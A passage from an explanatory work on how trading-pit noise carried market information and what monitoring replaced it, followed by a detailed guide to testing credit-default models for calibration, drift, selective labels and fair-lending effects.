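### The silent counterpart

Coval and Shumway conclude that electronic markets would lose information that traders had picked up from the pit. But their controls cover completed trades and prices and leave out unaccepted bids and offers, which made up part of the noise. An electronic exchange records every bid and offer it receives, so sound might have added much less to a full electronic record than it did to a record of trades.

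Harris and Saad (2014), in *The Sound of Silence*, looked for an equivalent signal in the electronic messages that traders use to enter and change orders. Using 2003 data from the NASDAQ stock market, they found that changes in message traffic predicted changes in prices and in the quantities on offer up to 75 seconds ahead. The result held after they controlled for past prices, volume and time of day. It also held in data they had not used to fit the model, a test that Coval and Shumway do not report for sound.

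Harris and Saad's evidence weakens the claim that a computer network cannot carry this kind of warning. It doesn't show that messages contain everything the noise did, because nobody recorded both in the same market. Shouting also took effort, whereas a program can send and cancel thousands of orders with almost none, so a burst of messages is weaker evidence than shouting that anyone urgently wants to trade. Programs send far more messages now than in 2003, and the relationship may have changed.

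### Sound and the perception of risk

Noise might also affect how well traders judge what they see. Payzan-LeNestour, Pradier and colleagues tested this on students in Sydney in *Impact of ambient sound on risk perception in humans* (2021). Each student watched a moving price line that was either very volatile or very calm for 50 seconds, then moderately volatile for 20 seconds. The student then rated the volatility of the second part from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

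After a volatile line, a line of medium volatility tends to look calmer than it is, and after a calm line it tends to look rougher. The researchers measured the gap between the medium line's average ratings in the two cases, which would be zero if people judged it correctly.

| Experiment | Students | Gap without sound | Gap with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading-floor recordings, loud with volatile prices and quiet with calm ones | 47 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
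| White noise of matching loudness | 54 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| White noise, but loud with calm prices and quiet with volatile ones | 51 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Sound widened the gap in the first two experiments. The difference in the third could be due to chance, though it was not clearly smaller than the other two. White noise also had an effect, so the students did not need to hear voices or other meaningful sounds for sound to affect them.

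Payzan-LeNestour and colleagues conclude that trading-floor sound sharpens the perception of risk while a market stays turbulent or calm, but worsens it when the market changes from one state to the other. They measured only the harm, and inferred the benefit by assuming that sound distorts the later judgement because people perceived the earlier extreme more clearly. But sound may have made volatile prices look more volatile than they were, which would increase the later distortion without improving anyone's judgement. The researchers could not test the benefit directly, because students would have rated the extreme lines 1 or 5 with or without sound.

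The researchers also asked professional traders why they sit so close together, without mentioning sound. Several said they liked the buzz, and the researchers suggest that traders notice its benefits but miss its drawbacks. In UNSW Business School's *Navigating the noise*, Payzan-LeNestour advises traders to seek noise in steady periods and avoid it during transitions. This advice is hard to follow because a trader would have to recognise a transition while the noise made it harder to judge. One researcher in the article says people who try to time the market would not want the noise, while another says they might benefit from it.

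### What happened when floors closed

Closures of trading floors provide evidence from real markets, but closing a floor removes much more than sound. *The effect of pit closure on futures trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2018) reports that after the Chicago closures of July 2015, the cost of trading on the electronic platform appears to have risen for livestock futures and fallen for Treasury futures. Treasury futures include the contract that Coval and Shumway studied, so this is mild evidence against a serious loss of information in that market. However, most trading had left the pits years earlier, and any loss might have occurred then.

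The change was more sudden at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which had kept a trading floor alongside its electronic system. It suspended floor trading on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE stocks with similar stocks elsewhere before and after the closure, which helps separate the effect of closing the floor from the pandemic's disruption of all markets.

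NYSE stocks did worse, with wider spreads (the gap between the best prices for buying and selling) and larger pricing errors. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors increased by 2–6%, so a 10-cent error would grow to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents.

The closure removed the brokers and their conversations as well as the noise. It also sent home the designated market makers, whose job is to keep trading orderly in particular stocks. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) explains that being on the floor lets them run difficult auctions by hand. Brokers returned in May 2020 and market makers in mid-June. Brogaard and colleagues conclude from two partial reopenings that meeting in person helps people pass on information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that clients can give brokers some freedom in how to carry out an order. None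 of this evidence separates the value of sound from the value of having people on the floor.

*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) is less favourable to the floor. It studies the closing auction, which matches many orders at once to set the day's final price. On the NYSE, floor brokers can add orders late in this process. Hu and Murphy found that the auction worked better while the floor was shut. The later journal version reports that price changes in the auction were more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on NASDAQ, which suggests that late orders were distorting prices.

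This conflicts with Roesch's statement that auction quality fell during the 2020 closure. The two studies may have measured different aspects of quality, but their disagreement is a good reason not to treat the closure as proof that human floors improve markets in general.

### The pit during the flash crash

The US flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a useful test because traders still worked in the S&P 500 futures pit in Chicago, while most trading in the index was in an electronic contract called the E-mini.

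A recording from that afternoon spread widely online. The speaker was Ben Lichtenstein, a commentator whose firm, Traders Audio, broadcast from the pit to subscribers, according to *What does a crash sound like?* (2010). *S&P 500 Futures Pit on May 6, 2010 (Flash Crash)* (2011) mistakenly describes him as a trader. The 2010 post also reports that the E-mini fell from 1130 to 1066.50 between 1:30 and 1:45 Chicago time, including 40 points in the last two minutes.

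Sounding Out!'s *The Noises of Finance* compares the service to play-by-play commentary that gave distant traders a sense of the mood. The recording is therefore one man's account of prices as they moved. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the pit's sound level that day, so we can't tell whether the pit grew louder before prices fell. A French art collective, rybn, later turned trading data from the crash into sound, adding a resonance effect to heighten the tension. The piece is an artistic response and provides no evidence about the pit.

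The noise did not prevent the crash, and the program most associated with the crash could not have used it. According to the US regulators' joint report of September 2010, a fund was using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast-trading firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

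The algorithm's rule treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Coval and Shumway's results suggest that an unusually agitated market may be able to absorb less. The fund could have guarded against this by giving the algorithm a minimum price or a limit based on market depth. The E-mini stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.

### Was the noise a safeguard?

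Traders in a pit could judge market conditions from the noise while trading went on. A trader who heard it rise could hold back the next order, so the noise sometimes influenced decisions before they took effect. But traders could not tell from it whether a particular order was wrong. If a broker misread an instruction to buy 50 contracts as 500, the pit would sound the same until the broker acted. The noise may also have caused some errors by making traders mishear each other.

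In open outcry, several people handled an order, which served as an informal check. A clerk or broker who received an order for a hundred times the usual quantity would probably ask about it. Electronic trading removed many of these people, and automatic limits on size and value took over this part of their work. A firm that wants to replace what it lost should therefore look at those limits before trying to replace the sound of the trading floor.

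Electronic markets also keep much better records. Staff in the bond pit had to reconstruct trade times from handwritten cards, so 7.6% of trades were recorded at exactly one second past the minute, when about 1.7% would be expected by chance. Records this poor would make it hard to show that a broker had unfairly favoured one customer, or to retrace a sequence of manipulative orders.

Lending never had a comparable sound, because lenders decide on applications separately and no crowd gets louder when borrowers are about to default. The move from open outcry to computers therefore cannot explain a verification gap in credit decisions.

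Pit noise still had advantages as a form of monitoring. Everyone in the pit heard it without having to open a message, whereas 97 e-mails went unread at Knight. It was also continuous, so people could notice a gradual change without waiting for a limit to trigger. Above all, it could reflect problems that nobody had thought to set an alert for, because traders might shout louder for any reason that made them anxious.

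Each of these advantages had a drawback. Only people near the pit could hear the noise, so customers elsewhere were at a disadvantage, which is partly why they paid for commentary like Lichtenstein's. A shared signal can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. And since nobody had defined what level of noise required action, nobody could check afterwards whether a trader had responded properly.

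The sound would also have made a poor alarm. Suppose a bell had rung whenever the sound rose by more than one standard deviation in a minute. If the changes followed a normal curve, it would have rung in about 16% of minutes, or 61 times a day. On Coval and Shumway's figures, about 2.7 of those 61 rings would have been followed within a minute by a move of two ticks or more, compared with 2.3 of 61 minutes chosen at random. Traders would soon have ignored the bell, as Citigroup's trader ignored the pop-up. Background noise was less of a nuisance because traders did not have to respond to it.

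### What replaced it

Trading firms now use several kinds of monitoring in place of the noise of the trading pit. The table compares what each reports, what someone must choose in advance, and whether a program could use it to stop an order.

| Signal | What it reports | What somebody must choose | Can it stop an order automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit noise | How urgently people nearby want to trade | Nothing | No |
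| Dashboard | Selected prices, positions and volumes | What to show, and who watches it | No |
| Alert | That a measure has passed a limit | The measure and the limit | Yes, if the firm links it to a block |
| Market depth | How much is on offer near the current price | How far from that price to count | Yes |
| Message rate | How fast traders enter, change and cancel orders | Which messages, and over what period | Yes |
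| Data turned into sound | Selected data, as notes or tones | The data, and how large a change must be | No |

Dashboards are the easiest to build, but they are also the most likely to be missed because people have to look at them. Alerts solve this problem only if they are rare and someone has the authority to act on them. For automated trading, market depth and message rates are more useful because a program can read them before it sends each order.

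Suppose the pension fund's algorithm is not allowed to send an order for more than 1% of the shares on offer within 0.5% of the current price. If 40,000 shares are on offer, as is normal, the limit is 400 and an order for 150 passes. If only 5,000 remain, the limit falls to 50 and the order has to wait or shrink. A trader in a pit could not have applied this rule consistently to thousands of orders.

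The true depth may be greater than the displayed quantity because some traders hide part of their orders, or smaller because others may display large orders that they intend to cancel. A firm can reduce the effect of orders meant to be cancelled by counting only those that have been in the market for a few seconds. It can also add a limit based on recent price changes in case the depth figure is wrong.

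Turning data into sound, which researchers call sonification, comes closest to imitating the pit. In *MARKETBUZZ*, Janata and Childs describe a system from the early 2000s that plays two notes when a price moves by a chosen amount. The second note is higher if the price rose and lower if it fell, and the musical instrument identifies the market. Traders at the pilot sites kept the system on, and some said they could follow prices without looking at the screen. These reports are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because Childs worked for Accentus, the company behind the system, and there was no comparison group.

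Janata and Childs also ran a controlled experiment in which 12 people watched two, four or eight columns of changing numbers and pressed a key when a number reached a multiple of ten. The researchers discarded one person's results. The others responded correctly 75% of the time without sound, 84% with plain beeps and 88% with the two notes. Most of the benefit therefore came from the alert itself, and the difference in accuracy between beeps and notes was not statistically significant when people watched four or eight columns. The notes did reduce mistakes about the direction of a move.

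The abstract of *MARKETBUZZ* also claims a larger benefit in a second experiment, in which people had another task to distract them. The main text says that an equipment failure delayed this experiment and that no results were available, so the claim is unsupported.

Other trials add little evidence. In *Finding Trading Patterns in Stock Market Data*, Nesbitt and Barrass (2004) combined a three-dimensional picture of market depth with sound and asked non-experts to predict the direction of share prices. They describe the results as complex. In *ADSM*, Storey and Vickers (2023) played a NYSE index as a continuous sound and concluded that it let traders follow the market while concentrating on other work, but they planned for only five to ten participants in their main study.

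The noise of the pit contained some information missing from the record of trades. None of these systems reproduces that main advantage, because they play only data that a computer already has and a designer has chosen. They may still help a person who has to watch several screens.

The trials are also weak evidence about rare failures. In Janata and Childs's experiment, events that needed a response occurred about every four seconds, while a trading desk may go months without a serious error. To find out whether sound would help its staff notice such an error, a firm could play the sound during normal work for several weeks, insert a few simulated faults without warning, and compare response times with those of staff who have only the screens.

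## Testing whether a credit model predicts repayment

A lender has to judge a new credit model almost entirely on loans it has already made, because borrowers can take a year or more to default on new ones. Suppose a lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default. It breaks even when about 7% of its borrowers default (300/4,300), so it should approve applicants whose probability of default is lower than that.

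The lender wants to replace its old scorecard with a machine-learning model. The usual tests start with the data and end with running the new model alongside the scorecard.

### Data checks

The lender has to check the data for duplicates, gaps and impossible values, and also check when each piece of information became available. A variable such as "calls from the collections team" would predict default almost perfectly in past data, because staff make those calls after a borrower misses a payment, but it would be useless for a new applicant. If the lender records when it learned each item, it can remove anything it learned after the application.

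Account balances can be misleading if they are recorded at the wrong time of day. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) used account records from the Danish lender Nykredit. Planned payments went through in batches between 2 and 4 a.m., with all outgoing payments before incoming ones. A balance taken at 3 a.m. could therefore show a large overdraft that was gone by morning, so the researchers used the balance at the end of each banking day.

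The definition of default also has to stay the same throughout the data. Besides the usual 90 days of arrears, Brunholm and colleagues count bankruptcy, write-offs and other signs of failure as default. If a lender used 60 days of arrears in its older records, the model would learn from a mixture of two outcomes.

The people in the data should resemble the people the model will score. Researchers use "credit scoring" to mean both judging new applicants and monitoring existing borrowers. A model that relies on a year of overdraft history may work well for existing borrowers but fail for new applicants, because the lender may have no such history for them.

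### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of how well a credit model ranks borrowers by risk is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose five borrowers had predicted default probabilities of 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 20%, and the ones at 5% and 20% defaulted. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a borrower who repaid. The model ranked five of the pairs correctly and got one wrong, because it gave 9% to a borrower who repaid and 5% to one who defaulted. Its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

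If the model had doubled all five probabilities, its AUC would be the same, although the lender would now refuse two more of the five at a 7% cut-off. The lender therefore also needs to test calibration, which means checking whether about 5% of the loans scored at 5% default. Here are invented results for 2,500 past loans:

| Predicted default probability | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
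|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 8% |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 90 | 18% |

The model puts the three groups in the right order, but its prediction for the middle group is badly wrong. If that prediction were right and borrowers defaulted independently, the group would usually have between 36 and 64 defaults. The lender would approve these applicants expecting a profit, but lose an average of $44 on each.

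The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of loans in each group. The gaps here are 0.2, 3 and 8 percentage points, which gives an error of about 2.9 points. A lender should also check the groups near its cut-off, because a large error at 40% risk changes no decisions if the lender refuses those applicants anyway.

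Checking calibration takes more data than people tend to expect. With only 100 loans in the middle group, the lender would expect five defaults, but eight would not be unusual.

### Later loans and new applicants

Developers often set aside a random fifth of their loan data for testing. Those loans come from the same years as the rest, so the test can't measure how well the model predicts repayment in a different economy. In a stricter test, developers build the model on, say, loans from 2022 and 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. According to the *guide to internal models EGIM*, a summary of European Central Bank guidance by the consultancy Management Solutions, validation of machine-learning models has to include both kinds of test.

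Even the later test is somewhat out of date. A lender that counts defaults over 12 months and runs the test in October 2026 can include only loans made by October 2025.

For more recent applicants, the lender can at least check whether they resemble the earlier ones. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of applicants in each score band when the developers built the model (e) with the share now (a):

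PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose 50% of applicants were low-risk, 30% medium-risk and 20% high-risk when the developers built the model, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low-risk band contributes 0.022 to the population stability index (PSI), the medium-risk band nothing and the high-risk band 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. Lenders commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major change. This population is stable by that convention, although the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

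The index also doesn't show whether applicants have become safer or riskier. If the shares had moved to 60%, 30% and 10%, the applicants would be safer than before, but the PSI would be higher, at 0.088. The index is most useful as a signal to look at the bands themselves.

A low PSI does not show whether people in each band still repay at the same rate. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a collections scorecard that looks stable while higher inflation or interest rates make borrowers less able to pay.

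### Comparison with the old model

The new model has to outperform the old one by more than chance would produce. In the Nykredit data, Brunholm and colleagues compared XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning program that combines many decision trees, with a linear model that uses daily account balances. The linear model's AUC was 0.0056 higher on test data from the original period. If the two models ranked equally well, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the researchers treat them as equal.

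Comparing decisions is often more informative than comparing AUCs. Suppose the lender runs both models on 10,000 past applicants, and each would approve 6,000 of them:

| | New model approves | New model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model approved | 5,000 applicants, 3% defaulted | 1,000 applicants, 9% defaulted |
| Old model refused | 1,000 applicants, outcome unknown | 3,000 applicants, outcome unknown |

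The two models give different decisions on 2,000 people. The 1,000 whom only the old model approved cost the lender $87,000, so refusing people like them would be an improvement. Whether to switch then depends on the 1,000 whom only the new model would approve.

If 3% of that group would default, the 970 good loans would earn $291,000 and the 30 bad ones would lose $120,000, for a profit of $171,000. If 12% would default, the lender would lose $216,000 on the group. With the $87,000 saved, the switch would gain $258,000 in the first case and lose $129,000 in the second. The lender can't tell from past data which would happen, because it never lent to these people.

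During shadow running, the new model scores live applicants while the old one still makes the decisions, so the lender still gets no repayment outcomes for the people the old model refuses. The lender can find out whether the new model receives its data in time, whether a supplier has changed a field from monthly to annual income, and how many applicants the new model would approve. After a year, it also has new outcomes for the people the old model approved.

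### Why the missing outcomes matter

The new model's prediction for the disputed group may be wrong even though it was accurate for everyone else, because past approvals may have relied on information that isn't in the data. Suppose the old process refused nearly everyone who had recently missed a payment on another loan, except for a few whom an underwriter approved after a reassuring phone call with their employer. Those few repaid well. Because the records don't include the phone calls, the new model predicts that people with missed payments are good borrowers and recommends approving all of them.

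*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and an algorithm's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on all defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on more recent methods, makes the same point about AI systems generally. The data used to evaluate a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

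Statisticians call refused applicants' repayment outcomes "missing at random" if the lender's decisions depended only on information in its records. Refused applicants would then default at the same rate as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. This no longer holds if underwriters also used unrecorded information that bears on repayment, and the outcomes are then "missing not at random". A fully automated lender that keeps all its data is closer to the first case. But a lender can rarely prove which case it is in, because the evidence would be in the missing outcomes.

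Repayment can be much worse among applicants as a whole than among those a lender accepts. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally refuse. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if the two samples are comparable, roughly 73–84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind.

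Few lenders have default rates anywhere near this high, so the size of the gap won't carry over to an ordinary bank. The direction probably will, because if a scorecard ranks applicants better than chance, the people it refuses should default at a higher rate than the people it approves. Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew everyone's outcome. A model seemed to let in 1.4% bad borrowers when judged on accepted loans alone, but the figure was 21% when it was judged on all applicants.

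### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders can try to infer whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice known as reject inference. One crude version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another labels each one according to the model's own prediction. A third, called parcelling, assumes that refused applicants default more often than approved ones with the same score, and the lender chooses how much more.

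Suppose the new model predicts a 4% default rate for the 1,000 disputed applicants. At that rate, lending to them would earn $128,000. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are riskier than their scores suggest, the result depends on a multiplier that the lender made up. At 1.5 times the risk, the default rate is 6% and the profit falls to $42,000. At twice the risk, the rate is 8% and the group loses $44,000.

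Kozodoi and colleagues tested several of these methods on Monedo's random sample. A model trained only on accepted loans had an AUC of 0.798. Labelling all refused applicants as bad cut it to 0.668. Parcelling and reweighting (which gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused ones) raised it only to about 0.804. Their own method, which adds labels only for refused applicants whose outcome seems clear, reached 0.817. They describe the potential gains as modest.

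They had more success at estimating how good a model is. Their procedure gives each refused applicant a random outcome, using a probability such as the current scorecard's estimate, then calculates the AUC for all applicants together and averages the result over many repetitions. Its typical error in estimating the AUC was 0.011, compared with 0.123 for a test on accepted loans only, though they tested it on one unusual lender. If a bank's scorecard is wrong about refused applicants, using its probabilities would carry that error into the AUC estimate.

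Other methods try to account for unrecorded information. The best known, from the economist James Heckman, models the approval decision and the outcome together. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, Heckman's method did better than theirs only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions, so a largely automated lender would gain little from it.

#### Loans from other lenders

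Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may know whether they repaid. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 disputed applicants borrowed elsewhere and 20 of them defaulted, a rate of 5%. This is real evidence, but the rate might not apply to the other 600, who may have found no lender because they were riskier, or may have stopped looking because they didn't badly need the money.

If none of the 600 would have defaulted, the rate for the whole group is 2%, and if all of them would have, it is 62%. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions. But the disputed group breaks even at about 70 defaults, so approving it makes sense if the lender believes that fewer than 50 of the 600, or about 8.3%, would default. An experienced underwriter might be able to judge whether that is plausible.

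The comparison also assumes that people would be equally likely to repay either lender's loan. Someone who defaulted on a loan at 30% interest might have managed the payments at 12%.

#### Lenient and strict loan officers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications, assigned at random. The strict officer approves 600 and sees 30 defaults. The lenient officer approves 800 and sees 64.

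To test a model, the lender takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and removes the 200 that the model rates riskiest. If 24 of the remaining 600 loans defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer while approving the same number of people. The calculation uses only known outcomes, and it works even if both officers relied on unrecorded impressions of the applicants.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the default rate among borderline applicants. The lenient officer made 200 more loans and had 34 more defaults, which suggests that 17% of the extra borrowers defaulted. This estimate also assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would.

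Contraction cannot test the model on the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. It can show what happens when a lender becomes stricter than its most lenient officer, but the lender would be lending to the disputed 1,000 for the first time. A lender whose old scorecard applied one cut-off to everyone has no lenient officer, but it may be able to use a past change in the cut-off instead, if the economy and the applicants were otherwise similar before and after.

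Later work has mostly made these limits more precise. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that many corrections need every type of applicant to have had some chance of approval. This is seldom realistic, because people whom everyone refuses have no recorded outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded information can make both the predictions and their evaluation wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single answer only by assuming both that outcomes are missing at random and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. Without these assumptions, it derives ranges for certain error measures.

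Researchers who lack repayment outcomes for refused applicants also struggle to test methods meant to correct for that gap. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used data on 360,000 loan applicants and generated artificial outcomes for them with a model trained on the funded ones. This allows a method's results to be checked against a known answer, but the artificial outcomes don't reflect anything underwriters knew that was missing from the records.

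### Lending to a random sample

The most direct remedy is to lend to some of the disputed applicants and wait to see whether they repay. If the lender picks them at random, their default rate is a fair estimate for the whole group, without any assumptions about the old scorecard or the underwriters.

Suppose the lender approves 300 of the 1,000 at random and 18 of them default, a rate of 6%. The standard error is the square root of 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 300, or about 1.37 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from roughly 3.3% to 8.7%. That still includes the break-even rate of 7%. A group of 1,000 could earn $158,000 at the lower end and lose $74,000 at the upper end. (A formula that copes better with small numbers of defaults gives 3.8% to 9.3%, which leaves the lender in the same position.)

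If the rate stayed at 6%, the lender would need about 2,300 trial loans before the interval excluded 7%. That is more than twice the size of the disputed group, so the trial would have to continue with new applicants for months.

A trial of 300 is still useful because it can rule out the worst mistakes. With nine defaults, or 3%, the interval would be about 1.1% to 4.9%, and the lender could approve the group with some confidence. With 36 defaults, or 12%, it would be 8.3% to 15.7%, and the lender should refuse. The result is inconclusive mainly when the true rate is near 7%, where approving and refusing have similar results anyway. With 18 defaults, or 6%, the lender might reasonably start approving the group while continuing to count defaults. If it had no other information, the chance that the true rate is above break-even would be only about one in four.

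At a 12% default rate, the trial's 300 loans would lose the lender $64,800. This is much less than the $216,000 at stake in the full group, a loss the lender would face again with each new 1,000 applicants. Defaults would also damage borrowers' credit records. The lender should leave out people who plainly can't afford the payments and sample only applicants on whom its two models disagree, instead of approving applicants at random as Monedo did.

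Digital lenders that make very small loans can more easily test applicants they would normally refuse. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian trial of 46,937 new applicants, half of whom the lender approved regardless of credit score. First loans were capped at amounts between about $2.75 and $35.75. The trial was designed to measure the effect on borrowers' lives, but the same design would show a lender how the applicants it normally refuses repay. Any lender could save money by making its trial loans smaller, but people may repay $30 more reliably than $5,000.

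### Why a model that passes can fail later

A model may pass all these tests and then fail because the applicants change or the economy does. These changes have different symptoms, which the table shows for a lender that approves a low-risk and a medium-risk group.

| | At release | Different applicants | Weaker economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of low-risk borrowers | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Their default rate | 2% | 2% | 4% |
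| Default rate of medium-risk borrowers | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Overall default rate | 2.8% | 4% | 5.6% |
| PSI | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |

With different applicants, the PSI rises far above the usual alarm level, even though every prediction is still right and both groups remain profitable. In the weaker economy, the PSI does not change, but the medium-risk group now loses $216 per loan. The AUC also gives little warning, because the model still ranks the two groups correctly. Only calibration reveals the problem, and full calibration results arrive a year late.

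Early arrears can show problems with the model before final repayment results are available. If 1% of a lender's borrowers normally miss their first payment, the lender should expect about 30 missed first payments among 3,000 new loans. Sixty would be far outside the normal range, and the lender could tighten its cut-off while it investigates.

Releasing the model may change who applies. A lender that starts approving people whom its competitors refuse will attract more of them, partly through brokers who learn which applications succeed. Some competitors may have refused these people for good reasons that don't appear in the lender's data. A random trial before release doesn't cover these people, because they haven't applied yet.

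Repayment records can become unreliable during a recession, when they are most useful for testing a credit model. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) tested a model on US loans made in 2020 and 2021. Unemployment reached 14.8%, but the two years' loans defaulted at rates of 0.68% and 1.00%, close to the 0.83–0.89% for the loans used to build the model. Emergency legislation had let borrowers postpone payments, which changed how lenders recorded distress. Adding economic conditions to the model helped only a quarter to a third as much as it had in the 2007–2009 crisis. Passing a test on one recession is therefore limited evidence that a model will predict repayment in the next.

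### Recent results outside the training period

Few published studies examine how credit models perform as they age. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that this literature is small compared with the many studies that compare one model with another. *PDx* (2025), which describes a system for digital lenders that keeps testing new models against the one in use, says that research often overlooks how time affects a model's performance.

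The most reassuring recent result is from Nykredit. Brunholm and colleagues built their models on 129,789 borrowers from 2017 to 2019 and applied them unchanged to 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024.

| Model | AUC, original period | AUC, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with daily balances | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Standard logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.882 |

All three models lost about 0.01 in AUC in the later period, so the machine-learning model declined no more than the simple ones. Its advantage over standard logistic regression in that period was only 0.003, about a third of what it had lost over time. The linear model did well because its data was more detailed. When the researchers gave it only month-end balances, its AUC on the original period's test data fell to 0.892.

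These borrowers had all held a loan for at least a year, so the lender knew far more about them than it would about an applicant. One of the researchers works for Nykredit. A stable AUC does not show whether the predicted probabilities stayed accurate while interest rates and inflation rose.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, report a model that aged much worse. They trained XGBoost on loans made from June 2007 to the end of 2009 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Its average AUC was 0.608, and its calibration error was 3.5 percentage points. A version retrained every year on the previous three years' loans had an average AUC of 0.661 and a calibration error of 2.5 points. Adjusting the old model's probabilities each year, without retraining it, reduced its calibration error to 2.6 points but did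 not improve its poor ranking of loans by risk.

This is a weak source because the text still contains drafting marks, the loans are old, and the original model was trained on data from a financial crisis. The comparison also gives retraining an unfair advantage. For example, the model for 2015 was trained on loans made up to the end of 2014, but a real lender would not yet have known the outcomes of many of those loans. A fair test would end the training data at least a year earlier, which would probably narrow the gap between the original and retrained models.

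*DefaultGNN* (2026) also found that XGBoost deteriorated when predicting company defaults. After training on 2018 data, it lost considerably more accuracy over 2019–2023 than the researchers' own model, which uses records of who buys from whom. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own model more carefully than the one they compare it with, so XGBoost's decline is more informative than the ranking of the two models. A lender can measure this decline on its own records by building the model using only data available in 2021, applying it unchanged to each later year, and noting how soon its calibration near the cut-off becomes too poor to use.

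## Checking that a credit refusal is lawful and explained

A credit model that predicts repayment well may still produce unlawful refusals, and the refusal letter may give the wrong reason. The lender therefore also needs to compare how the model treats legally protected groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, and to check the reasons in the letter against what lowered the applicant's score.

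### What an approval ratio shows

If a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B, the approval ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Since 1978, US employment regulators have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders borrowed this rule of thumb, and 0.75 is below its threshold of 0.8.

The ratio means little if there are few applicants. With 20 people in each group, 12 and 9 approvals would also give 0.75, but chance alone often produces a gap of three people. At a large lender, the ratio can look acceptable even when the gap affects many people. Approval rates of 60% and 57% give 0.95, but among 100,000 applicants from group B the gap amounts to 3,000 loans. If the lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of group B, the ratio is 0.98, but the lender refuses group B twice as often.

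Even a reliable ratio of 0.75 does not prove that the lender treats similar people differently. Suppose the lender approves 90% of low-risk applicants and 30% of high-risk ones, whatever their group. If half of group A and a quarter of group B are low-risk, the approval rates are 60% and 45%, which gives a ratio of 0.75.

Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo found that recorded risk factors, such as credit scores and leverage, explained most of the difference in US mortgage refusal rates between minority and white applicants. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and their analysis suggested that risk factors missing from their data explained at least some of it. This is good evidence against widespread unequal treatment of similar applicants, but it does not show whether lenders needed to use all of those risk factors, or whether another measure of risk would have produced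 a smaller difference in refusal rates.

The test also requires the lender to know who belongs to each group. US lenders generally may not ask about race on loans other than mortgages, so testers estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose a fifth of the people they place in group B really belong to group A, and the lender approves these people at group A's rate. The measured approval rate for group B is then 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60%, or 48%. The ratio rises to 0.80, so the model appears to meet the four-fifths rule.

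### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed rules. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B described an "effects test", which lawyers call disparate impact. Under this test, a practice that looked neutral but had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a method with a less disparate effect would reasonably have met the same need.

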